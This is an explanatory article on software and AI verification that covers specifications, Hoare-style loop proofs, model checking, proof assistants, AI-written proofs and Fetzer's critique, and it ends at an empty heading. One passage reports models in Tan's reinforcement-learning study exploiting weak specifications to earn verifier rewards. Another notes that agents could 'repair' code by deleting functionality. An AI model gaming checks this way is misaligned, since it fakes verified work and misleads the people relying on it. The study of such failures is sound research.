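# Verification of software and AI systems: formal proof, expert review and the limits of agreement

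## What does it mean to verify a system?

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, a statement of what the system must do or must never do. Engineers verify aircraft controls, medical devices, processors and everyday software. Mathematicians do something similar when they check a colleague's proof. Verifying AI models is harder because nobody writes down in advance everything a trained model should do. A check can be a proof, a set of tests, or the judgement of experts who have examined the work.

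According to Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) in *Software is Infrastructure*, software needs its own methods because a program is a text, and people sometimes need to know what it will do from reading alone, before any machine runs it. A wall, by contrast, obeys the laws of physics from the moment it stands, so a builder can load it to see whether it holds. One of their software examples is a command of a few characters that deletes a user's entire home directory. They advise readers to study the manual rather than try it.

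### From needs to a running machine

A *system* can be anything from a ten-line function to a hospital's whole computer network. A *property* is a single claim about behaviour that either holds or fails, such as "the program never reads past the end of a list", and a *specification* usually contains many properties. The *implementation* is what somebody builds to meet the specification. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of a software testing textbook, add that "specification" and "implementation" are roles. A detailed design is the implementation when engineers compare it with the overall design, and the specification when they compare the source code with it.

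Between what people need and a working device lie three steps, and a mistake can enter at each.

| Step | Typical mistake | Checks that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| From people's needs to the written specification | The specification omits something that people need | Interviews, prototypes, expert review of the specification |
| From the specification to the program | The program breaks a stated requirement | Proof, testing, expert review of the code |
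| From the program to the running machine | The compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) or the hardware alters the program's behaviour | Tests on the machine itself, separate checks of compiler and hardware |

Having users try the finished product tests all three steps at once, but a failure does not show which step was at fault.

In 2018 the British Health Secretary announced that many women aged 68 to 71 had missed invitations to a final routine breast screening since 2009. An estimate at the time was that between 135 and 270 women may have died earlier as a result. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the final report traced the problem to a mismatch between the national service specifications and the IT system, which defined age differently.

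The step from program to machine is easier to overlook. Bernardi and colleagues print two almost identical programs for the factorial of n (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), one in OCaml and one in Haskell. For n = 30, the Haskell program returns 265,252,859,812,191,058,636,308,480,000,000, which is correct. The OCaml program returns 458,793,068,007,522,304. OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed number of bits and wrap around without warning when a result is too large, whereas the Haskell program used integers that grow as needed. A proof that assumes the whole numbers of school arithmetic would therefore hold for the Haskell program but not for the OCaml one.

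### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, the software engineer Boehm (1984) expressed the distinction as two questions that textbooks still repeat: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

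Pezzè and Young draw the same distinction by what is being compared. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a design and the code, while validation compares a description, or the finished system, with what people need. A specification should therefore be precise enough that nobody can dispute whether a given behaviour is acceptable. Validation, however, always involves human judgement, with its misunderstandings and disagreements. In *The difference between verification and validation*, Easterbrook (2010), who drafted definitions for NASA's software verification facility in the 1990s, likewise calls verification relatively objective and validation extremely subjective.

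A system can pass verification and still fail its users. InfoQ, a site for software developers, gives the example of a customer who wants a project report at the end of every month. The analyst turns this into a formal rule that the system generates a report whenever a project is active on the last day of a month. If a project starts on the 3rd and ends on the 20th of the same month, the program follows the rule and generates no report, even if the customer expected one. Only the customer can say whether the request was meant to cover such a project.

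The current engineering standard for verification and validation is IEEE 1012-2024, which covers systems, software and hardware. IEEE, the professional body of electrical and electronics engineers, published it in August 2025 to replace the 2016 edition (IEEE, 2025). Engineers who follow it check whether the output of each stage of development meets the requirements for that stage (verification, in Boehm's sense) and whether the finished product does what its users need (validation). Their methods include analysis, review, inspection and testing.

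Not all sources draw the distinction this way. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, an entry in a reference wiki for systems engineers, quotes the 2004 edition of the same standard, which counts evidence that software satisfies the system requirements allocated to it as validation. The Project Management Institute distinguishes the two partly by who takes part. It describes verification as often internal, in a definition quoted in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, and validation as often involving outside customers. Bernardi and colleagues define formal verification as a kind of "software validation". National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces "verification" to the Latin for "truth" and "validation" to the Latin for "to be worth", but reports that practitioners did not try to separate the two activities.

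Easterbrook went further and, after carefully drawing the distinction, advised practitioners to forget it and treat the field as a toolbox for asking different kinds of questions about software. His later study of climate modellers partly explains the appeal of this advice. They refine their programs step by step and never have a detailed specification, so definitions that depend on one suit their work poorly. Where a specification exists, the distinction is worth keeping, because a proof can only relate the system to its written specification.

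### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Suppose a customer orders a program that sorts lists of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, meaning that out[i] ≤ out[j] for any two positions i < j in the output.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification for every possible input, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. A correct proof of this takes one line. A tester who ran the program on a million random lists and checked that each output was in ascending order would find no failures.

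The missing condition is that every value occurs in the output as many times as it occurs in the input. For [3, 1, 2], the value 1 occurs once in the input and never in the output, so the program fails. The program hasn't changed, but under the new specification it gives a correct answer only when the input is empty.

Small differences in wording change which outputs a specification allows. "Every output item comes from the input" would still allow the empty list. "The same values appear in both" would allow [1, 3] as an answer to [3, 1, 3], losing one of the 3s. And if the customer took "ascending" to mean that each number must be larger than the one before, no output for [3, 3] could both keep the two 3s and be ascending. Pezzè and Young call such a contradictory specification ill-formed, and engineers can detect the fault without consulting users.

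Under these two conditions, a list of plain numbers has exactly one correct output. A list of customers sorted by surname may have several, because two people called Smith can appear in either order, and the user may or may not need them to keep their original order. The conditions also don't limit running time, so a program that took a year to sort a thousand names could satisfy them.

### Testing, proof and expert review

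Evidence that a program meets its specification comes from experimenting with the program, reasoning about it and inspecting it (Easterbrook, 2012, lecture).

Testing is a form of experiment in which someone runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. A failed test shows that something is wrong in the program or in the test, but a passed test shows very little about other inputs. Dijkstra (1969) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he knew of an exception, since a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them, but this is rarely practical. Pezzè and Young consider a function that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing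 them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. (They print 30,000 years because they rounded 2⁶⁴ up to 10²¹.) High confidence in each part of a large program does not ensure high confidence in the whole either. If a program has a thousand independent parts, each 99.9 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Testing does have the advantage of exercising the real machine, including the compiler and processor.

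A proof covers every input at once, by deduction from the text of the program and the meaning of its language. A formal proof is written in a logical language so that a program can check every step, usually in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Proofs can expose faults that years of use have not. Bernardi and colleagues recount how a team working with KeY, a tool for proving programs correct, found a bug in the sorting algorithms of Python and Java. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end, and the same limit applies to almost every interesting property of program behaviour. This implies only that each automatic technique fails on at least one program, but Pezzè and Young warn that failure is common in practice.

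Expert review is judgement by qualified people who examine the code, design, tests and specification. A reviewer who knows what sorting is would reject the program that returns nothing, even if the specification allowed it. Much depends on how independent the reviewers are from the developers. The National Research Council, writing about the Space Shuttle, separated three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that reviewers take no part in development and form their own view of the problem, managerial independence means that they choose what to examine, and financial independence means that the developers don't control their budget. The US Navy arranged this for its Trident submarines by having one laboratory write the software and another check it. However, the Air Force had found that reviewers far from the daily work deliver their findings late. Reviewers inside the team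 are quicker, but they risk unknowingly approving faulty group decisions.

Each kind of evidence misses things that another can catch. Bernardi and colleagues cite a bug in Amazon's database DynamoDB that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. Amazon's engineers said that formal methods, meaning mathematical reasoning about a model of the system, found design bugs that no other technique they knew of could find.

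### Soundness and the trusted base

Anyone who relies on a checker needs to know whether it can accept false claims or reject true ones. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. Testing is not sound, because a faulty program can pass every test. A sound checker may still reject correct programs, and one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Java's compiler, for example, rejects any program in which some path might use a variable before giving it a value, even when a human reader can see that the program never takes that path. Pezzè and Young show a short loop that runs correctly in C but that Java forbids for this reason. The rule takes some freedom from programmers but eliminates this class of error. The tradeoff can be worse in other cases, since a sound analysis may produce so many false alarms that the few real faults are hard to find.

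Soundness concerns the checker alone. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the running system. For a proved sorting program, it includes the kernel, which is the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step. It also includes the mathematical description of the programming language, which matters, as the factorial programs showed. The compiler and the processor belong to it too, unless someone has verified them as well. The writer of the proof is not part of the trusted base, because a sound kernel rejects bad steps whether they come from a careless student or an AI model.

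Any claim that a system has been verified therefore raises two questions. Does the system meet the specification, and who says that the specification is right? The second gets less attention, and neglecting it may do more damage. Replying to a reader who wondered why engineers bother with validation, Easterbrook wrote that most software-related accidents result from a failure of validation, in which the software did the wrong thing in a situation that its developers should have anticipated. He gave no figures. A proof cannot replace validation, because it starts from the specification. For the monthly report, there is at least one customer to ask, but the software of an airliner affects pilots, passengers, the airline and a regulator, who may want different things.

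## How does a proof show that a program meets its specification?

In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the method of proving programs correct to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Many current tools follow Hoare's scheme.

### Hoare triples

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare placed a piece of a program, Q, between two assertions, which are statements about the values of its variables. The assertion before Q is the *precondition* P, and the one after it is the *postcondition* R. Textbooks now write this as {P} Q {R} and call it a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true when Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} holds, but {x > 0} x := x − 1 {x > 0} does not, because a run that starts with x = 1 ends with x = 0.

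Hoare gave a rule for each way of building a program. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition, replacing the variable with the expression assigned to it. For x > 10 to be true after x := x + 1, x + 1 > 10 must be true before it. The rule of composition joins two pieces of program when the first guarantees what the second needs. The rules of consequence let us infer a weaker claim from one already proved, so a program that guarantees x = 5 also guarantees x > 0.

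Loops are harder because the number of times a loop will run may not be known in advance. Hoare's solution was to find an assertion, now called a *loop invariant*, that stays true however many times the loop repeats. Suppose that whenever the invariant I and the loop condition B are both true, one pass through the loop body S leaves I true. Then if I is true when the program reaches the loop, it is still true after any number of passes, including none. If the loop ends, I is true and B is false. In symbols, {I and B} S {I} gives {I} while B do S {I and not B}.

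### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example finds the quotient q and the remainder r when x is divided by y:

```
q := 0
r := x
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The precondition is that x and y are whole numbers with x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is that x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which leaves exactly one correct answer for each x and y. The invariant is x = q·y + r with r ≥ 0. For 17 divided by 5, the run looks like this:

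| Passes completed | q | r | q·5 + r | Is r ≥ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no |

The fourth column never changes, but the table covers only one pair of inputs. A proof has to cover all of them.

Before the first pass, q = 0 and r = x, so q·y + r = 0·y + x = x. Since x ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 as well, so the invariant holds.

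Now suppose that the invariant holds at the start of some pass. The program makes that pass only if r ≥ y, so the new remainder, r − y, is at least 0. The new quotient is q + 1, and (q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + y + r − y = q·y + r, which is still x. The invariant therefore holds again at the end of the pass. (Halfway through the pass it fails, because the program has already subtracted y but has not yet added 1 to q. This does no harm, since the rule only requires the invariant at the start and end of each pass.)

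When the loop ends, its condition is false, so r < y. Together with the invariant, this gives x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which is the postcondition.

The loop must also stop. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and r never falls below 0, so there can be at most x passes.

Hoare's proof has twelve numbered lines, each justified by a rule, an axiom or a lemma, and he remarked that formal proofs are "excessively tedious". His rules give no way to prove that a program stops, and his precondition allowed the divisor y to be 0, in which case the loop subtracts 0 forever. The triple is still true, because it only concerns runs that finish. Computer scientists call this *partial correctness*, and *total correctness* when the proof also shows that the program stops. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives a version for the verification tool Why3 that requires a divisor above 0 and names r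 as the loop's *variant*, a quantity that must fall with every pass and cannot fall forever.

Filliâtre's Why3 version also closes a loophole. Hoare's postcondition mentions x and y but allows the program to change them. A program that sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 therefore satisfies the postcondition for every input, just as the empty list satisfied the careless specification of sorting. In Filliâtre's version the two inputs are fixed, so a program cannot do this.

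Attempting a proof can reveal a mistake that a test misses. Suppose the programmer writes r > y instead of r ≥ y. For 17 and 5, the program still makes three passes and returns the correct answer. For 10 and 5, it stops too early, with q = 1 and r = 5. In the proof, the first two steps still work, but the end of the loop now gives only r ≤ y, while the postcondition needs r < y. This failed step points to the faulty condition without anyone having to think of trying 10 and 5.

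Most of the ingenuity goes into choosing the invariant. The assertion r ≥ 0 remains true after every pass, but it is too weak to imply anything about the quotient. An invariant must also contain enough information to guarantee that it still holds after the next pass. The assertion q ≤ x is true throughout every real run, but it does not meet this requirement on its own. It allows a state in which q equals x and r is still at least y, and the next pass would then make q larger than x, even though no real run reaches that state.

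### What undecidability rules out

No tool can make program proof routine by always finding the right invariant, because Turing's result on halting rules out a tool that always stops with the correct answer for every program and specification. A particular program can still be proved to meet its specification, as the division example shows. A tool can also avoid the limit by answering "unknown" in some cases or by handling only systems with finitely many states. Checking a finished formal proof is a mechanical task that always ends, however hard the proof was to find.

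In any sound logic with checkable proofs, some programs run forever but have no proof that they do. If every such program had a proof, one could decide whether any given program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs in order of length. Eventually either the program would stop or the proof would turn up, but no method can decide halting for every program. Programmers usually have a reason for believing that their loops stop, though, and that reason can be the start of a proof.

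The main families of tools deal with these limits in different ways, and they ask for different amounts of work from their users.

### Model checking

A model checker explores every state that a system can reach. A state consists of the values of all the system's variables and the point each component has reached. The user supplies a description of the system and a property, such as "two trains are never on the same stretch of track". If the tool finds a violation, it returns a trace, which is the sequence of steps that led there. Donaldson (2026) recalls how quickly the model checker SPIN gave him a trace when he was a student. He notes that the bug may be in the protocol or in the specification, and that somebody still has to decide which.

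The user has fairly little to do, but the computation may be impossible in practice. Ten components with ten states each have up to 10 billion combined states, and twenty such components have up to 10²⁰. Researchers call this growth the *state explosion*. It affects even systems with finitely many states, for which the problem is decidable in principle.

Researchers have found many ways to shrink the search. One is abstraction, which discards detail, for example by recording whether a number is positive but not its value. The missing detail can cause false alarms. The tool can then restore some of it and try again, but Donaldson warns that this cycle may go on without ever producing a proof. Another method treats symmetric arrangements as one. If ten identical machines are all connected to one another, this can combine up to 3,628,800 arrangements, but in a ring of ten machines it reduces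 the number only about tenfold. Symbolic methods represent large sets of states by formulas, and they can be very sensitive to how the user has modelled the system.

Verifying a program can still take a lot of human work, as a campaign to verify the standard library of the programming language Rust shows. Contributors used Kani, a model checker for Rust, and wrote a *harness* for each function, which is a small program that calls the function with arbitrary inputs. According to Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, they wrote 725 harnesses by hand in the first year, but progress levelled off around October 2025 with only a small fraction of the library covered. Engineers at Amazon Web Services then built a tool to generate harnesses. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes the campaign as the largest reported for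 any software library. Its machine-checked proofs cover only certain kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array, and fall far short of proving full correctness.

### Verifiers that call an automatic solver

With tools such as Dafny and Why3, the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants in the program. The tool turns them into logical formulas called *verification conditions*. For the division loop, one of these is the second step of the proof above: if x = q·y + r and r ≥ y, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y). The tool passes each formula to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that would make the formula false. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the condition holds.

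When everything goes well, the user never writes a proof. But someone still has to supply the invariants, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that such annotations require knowledge of logic that most software developers have never encountered. It describes a tool that uses a language model to propose missing annotations.

A failed proof attempt is also hard to interpret. The program may be wrong, an annotation may be missing, or the solver may have run out of time. Formulas about all values of a variable often cause trouble, because the solver uses heuristics to choose which values to try, and those choices depend on the formula's exact form. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can make a successful proof fail. At AWS, small and seemingly unrelated edits have made previously verified code fail verification. Engineers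 working on the company's verified authorization engine found that the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed deployments.

The same thing can happen even when nobody changes the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-handling code that Ochem had proved seven years earlier in SPARK, a language for high-integrity software. The code was still correct, but a newer version of the prover could no longer prove it, and he estimated that repairing the proof by hand would take several days. Ochem is an executive at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

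### Proof assistants

A proof assistant gives the user much more control but requires much more work. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Rocq user starts with the statement to prove, called the goal, and applies commands called *tactics*. Each tactic either proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. For the division loop, one tactic might expand (q + 1)·y into q·y + y, and the next might cancel the two y terms. When no goals remain, Rocq's kernel checks the complete proof the tactics have built, so a mistake in a tactic does not cause Rocq to accept an invalid proof.

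This design concentrates trust in a small program that other people can rewrite from scratch. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that its kernel has versions in several programming languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. When the Lean and Mathlib communities checked a 17-million-line mathematical proof in November 2026, they used several kernels. Two of these have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

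The two best-known proofs of this kind for software are those of seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Its developers used Isabelle to carry out a *refinement* proof, which shows that the specification allows everything the C code can do. The program has 8,700 lines of C, and the refinement proofs have around 165,000 lines, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. With libraries and supporting material, the whole development is about 200,000 lines. Donaldson takes these figures from the developers' paper.

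Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give the effort as about two person-years to build seL4 and twenty to verify it. (Tu, Zhao and colleagues give 22 person-years for the verification, which is what those two figures add up to.)

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. This proof covers most of the step from program to running machine, which a proof about source code does not cover. According to figures Donaldson cites from its developer's paper, CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq (then called Coq): about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the meaning of the languages involved and 32,000 for the correctness proof. That is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Tu and colleagues report that a later, larger version took 100,000 lines and six person-years.

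Proofs also have to be updated when a program changes, which adds to the cost of verification. When the seL4 team added one feature, called reply capabilities, updating the proofs took about a person-year. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this problem in 1979, and Donaldson quotes their claim that the constant modification of programs "sounds the death knell for verification". The seL4 team did keep its proofs up to date, but few organisations have the resources to do the same for software that changes every week.

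### What AI-written proofs have changed

An unreliable author can still be useful if a proof assistant checks its proofs. If a language model proposes q ≤ x as the invariant of the division loop, the attempt fails and the model can try something else. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it therefore does not matter if models "hallucinate nonsense". Donaldson agrees that a bad guess can only waste time and computing power, provided that the checker works and people examine the specification carefully. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of Claude agents formalised the proof of the theorem, Lean checked the proof, and a separate comparison confirmed that the statement matched an existing one.

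Donaldson dates the change in models' abilities to late 2025. He had never used Lean, but with AI assistance he quickly completed a sizeable proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar surprise from someone who works on formal methods. The coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as "project manager". Both accounts are personal impressions, and published experiments show more clearly where the difficulty lies.

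Tu and colleagues built AutoRocq, an agent that can look up existing lemmas, try a tactic, read Rocq's error message and revise its plan. In tests, it proved 48.0 per cent of mathematical lemmas and 30.9 per cent of verification conditions from a standard collection of C programs. It proved about a tenth more of the verification conditions than the best of five earlier systems, which implies that system proved roughly 28 per cent. In one successful case, the agent made 59 attempts, of which 48 failed, and finished in under three minutes. The failed attempts do not make the finished proof any less sound.

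Weak specifications can spoil an experiment of this kind. In his MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The reward rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems, much like the sorting program that returned nothing. After he removed the faulty tasks and gave the models several attempts with feedback, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent, a smaller gain but a much better measure of whether the models could solve the intended problems.

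Tan also tested how much a better search could improve a model's results without further training. On a pilot set of Lean tasks, letting the model repair its mistakes gave a pass rate of 46.2 per cent, while a system that also broke problems into smaller parts and revised its proofs reached 69.2 per cent. Early results were weak on tasks from a real cryptographic library, where a proof depends on many other files.

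*lf-lean*, from the AI and verification company Theorem, reports a much higher figure for a different task. AI models translated 97 per cent of the 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq into Lean, with proofs that the translations were correct. A program could generate the specification for each translation from the original text because the book's contents are already formal. Ordinary software offers no such starting point.

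In October 2026 Theorem and the AI company Anthropic announced OSS-Verify, a project that uses another source of ready-made specifications. Many open-source libraries have a *fuzz harness*, a short program that feeds random data into the library to provoke a crash. Lim and colleagues describe how OSS-Verify turned these tests into theorems. It compiled each library and its harness into a single program, with extra checks that make illegal memory accesses cause a crash. It then generated the statement that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, and a Claude agent wrote a proof in Rocq. If the agent found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the statement for the new version. Because an agent could "repair" a program by removing functionality, the system penalised changes and recorded them for audit.

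The project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and all the proofs together have about 180 million, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Such a proof shows that one test never crashes. It is three times as long as the entire seL4 development but establishes far less. The length of a proof used to be a rough guide to the labour behind it, but this is no longer true of AI-written proofs.

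Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness was never meant to be a specification. They illustrate this with a small library they wrote for reading data in pieces. Its harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof can show that this never fails. But the library checks each request against the stream's total length instead of the bytes remaining, so two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream return 16 bytes from beyond its end. The library is unsafe even though the theorem is true, because the theorem covers only a single read.

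They then built harnesses for 29 of the libraries with published proofs. These harnesses make calls in any permitted order and use, on average, 89.3 per cent of the functions each library offers, compared with 22.1 per cent for the original fuzz harnesses. The researchers haven't proved that the new harnesses never fail, and have published them as challenges for others. The proofs will be harder because they need invariants that hold after any sequence of calls. In the small library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, which the faulty comparison fails to ensure. For real libraries, AI agents will have to find invariants that involve complicated structures in memory.

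Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence also hope to verify software with AI systems that write Lean. Donaldson expects AI to help most with writing and repairing proofs, so a change like the one that took the seL4 team a person-year might become routine. He expects it to help less with model checking, because even a capable language model cannot reduce the number of states in a system.

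Donaldson's own project, Keystone, is a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The agency's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The team has recently begun to build verified software for running large language models for many users at once. Donaldson chose this target partly because it has an unusually clean specification. A well-defined mathematical function determines the next token (a word or part of a word) from the model's numerical weights and the preceding text. Real servers compute this function with elaborate shortcuts that save memory and time, and the team wants to prove that the shortcuts don't change the result. Such a proof would show that the server runs the model faithfully, but not that the model's answers are good.

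## What can still be wrong with a proved system?

A proved system can still fail, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the system. The machine may behave differently from the description, the specification may leave out something that people need, and the program that checked the proof may have a bug. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification could never do what its supporters claimed, because of the gap between the description and the machine.

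### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer's main target was Hoare, who had written that purely deductive reasoning from a program's text can, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running it. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, objected that this confuses algorithms, which are logical structures, with programs, which make physical things happen. His argument has four steps:

1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises, and both are statements about formal objects such as numbers, lists and algorithms.
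2. A running program is a physical process in a particular machine.
3. Only experience can tell us what a physical process will do, and experience never gives the certainty of a proof.
4. Therefore no proof can establish, by itself, what a machine will do when it runs a program.

He concluded that verification as a complete guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

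The division program illustrates his point. When it divides 17 by 5, it has q = 2 and r = 7 after two passes. Suppose radiation then flips one bit in memory and turns the 7 (111 in binary) into a 3 (011). The loop stops, because 3 is less than 5, and the program returns a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 3. Every line of the proof is still correct, but its conclusion applies only if r keeps its value until the program changes it, and the bit flip violated that condition.

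Hoare may not have held the view that Fetzer attacked. The mathematician Richard Dudley complained in a letter that Hoare's original sentence was about running a program "in any given environment", words that the logician Jon Barwise had left out when he quoted it. Dudley added that Fetzer had quoted selectively from a later essay, in which Hoare called programming a mathematical activity but then admitted that "all the actual evidence" was against this ideal.

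### The replies

Ten computer scientists responded to Fetzer's article in the same journal. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused the editors of neglecting their duty. The editor in chief replied that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

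The letter also objected that researchers in the field did not claim absolute guarantees, and that an argument dismissing anything less than certainty would count equally against every other way of analysing a program without running it. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had claimed certainty in substance, if not in those words. He also denied having called verification useless, and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. In a later online exchange, he insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

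Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), describes a letter in which Bevier, Smith and Young defended verification as a physical science that aims at accurate predictions. They admitted that a physical AND gate does not always behave like the logical function "and". But they argued that the difference is small, and that anyone who denies that mathematics can usefully describe such a gate would have to say the same about the rest of physics.

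Barwise thought that both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it represents. A theorem about a program is a theorem about a model of a computer, and it applies to a real computer only if the model fits that computer. People design computers and know how they work, so he considered these models better than most in applied mathematics.

In *Program and Code* (2022), Hähnle uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. Fetzer showed that nobody can prove code correct, but wrongly inferred that nobody can prove programs correct. Hähnle argues that the gap between program and code is not wide enough to make proofs pointless, because the tools that turn programs into code introduce few errors, and memory and communication hardware can detect and correct many of their own errors.

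Hähnle also shows that the model is partly a choice. Most verification tools let users treat a program's integers as unlimited whole numbers, even when large results wrap around, as they did in the OCaml factorial program. Users accept this because it makes proofs much easier and they usually expect the numbers to stay small. He therefore wants every claim of correctness to come with a description of the context in which people will use the program.

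Paulson replied in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that the argument works only against someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. But testing also has a weakness, because software is less predictable than a car. After half an hour of driving a car, a driver can guess how it will handle a hill it hasn't climbed. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

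Fetzer was right that a proof alone cannot guarantee what a machine will do. The same is true of the calculations behind a bridge, so engineers also test the materials and inspect the structure. His philosophical argument doesn't show that proofs are a waste of effort, because that depends on how often verified systems fail in practice and why.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a shorter reply that takes the word "impossible" literally. If the specification is always true, every program meets it, including programs that run on real hardware, and the proof takes one line. This reply is correct, but it works only because the specification places no requirements on the program.

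### Can a machine check that the specification is right?

Barwise was more worried about specifications than about hardware. He wrote that many bugs in finished programs are failures to anticipate a situation in which people will use the program. Preventing them would require a model of the surroundings and the users, including what users believe about the program and whether they can handle a mouse. He thought this would be much harder than modelling a computer or the solar system.

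Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that a machine cannot, even in principle, check whether a specification says what people mean. They credit the idea to Fetzer. Suppose we want to check that a formal statement S matches an informal intention Q. A mechanical check can only compare formal statements, so we must first write Q formally, as S′. We then need to know whether S′ matches Q, which is the same problem we had with S. Each new formal statement raises the problem again, until a person judges that one of them says what was meant.

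The customer asked for a monthly project report. The analyst's rule, S, produces a report if a project is active on the last day of the month. A colleague's rule for the same request, S′, produces one if the project is active on any day of the month. A machine can prove that the two rules differ and return an example, such as a project that runs from the 3rd to the 20th, but it cannot deduce which rule the customer wanted.

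However, the machine has made the customer's task much easier. Instead of reading two formal rules, the customer only has to say whether a project that ended on the 20th should get a report. The regress implies that someone must eventually answer a question like this, but not that people must do most of the work.

The claim that a mechanical check needs two formal statements is also true only of proofs. A language model can read the customer's email, compare it with the rule and point out a likely mismatch. It may be wrong, as a consultant may be, so we would have to measure its accuracy before relying on it. Kallel and El Louadi reply that any benchmark for this purpose consists of pairs that people have already judged to match. This is a good reason to think human judgement must set the standard, but people would not have to judge every new statement. When the original is already formal,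 as when a textbook is translated from Rocq into Lean, a machine can do the whole comparison, because somebody made the judgement when they wrote the original.

Because of the regress, some human judgement must remain, but machines may still be able to help match specifications with intentions, and their help may improve.

Human judgement is fallible too, even in very careful projects. Flyspeck was the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 (about 74 per cent) of space. Kallel and El Louadi recount a problem that Scharf noticed in 2017. Inside a ball of radius r, edge effects can raise an arrangement's density slightly above this limit, so the theorem allows an extra term c/r. The intended statement has one constant c that works for every arrangement, but Hales, who led the project, proved a statement that lets c depend on the arrangement.

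The two versions differ only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a constant". If c = 5 worked for every arrangement, then at a radius of 1,000 no arrangement's density would exceed π/√18 by more than 0.005. If each arrangement has its own c, there may be no single radius large enough for all of them. Both versions imply that the density of any one arrangement cannot stay above π/√18 as the ball grows, so the mistake did not make the main result false. But a kernel accepts either version if its proof is valid, so only a reader who knows which one the mathematicians wanted can notice the mistake.

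### Where verified systems have failed

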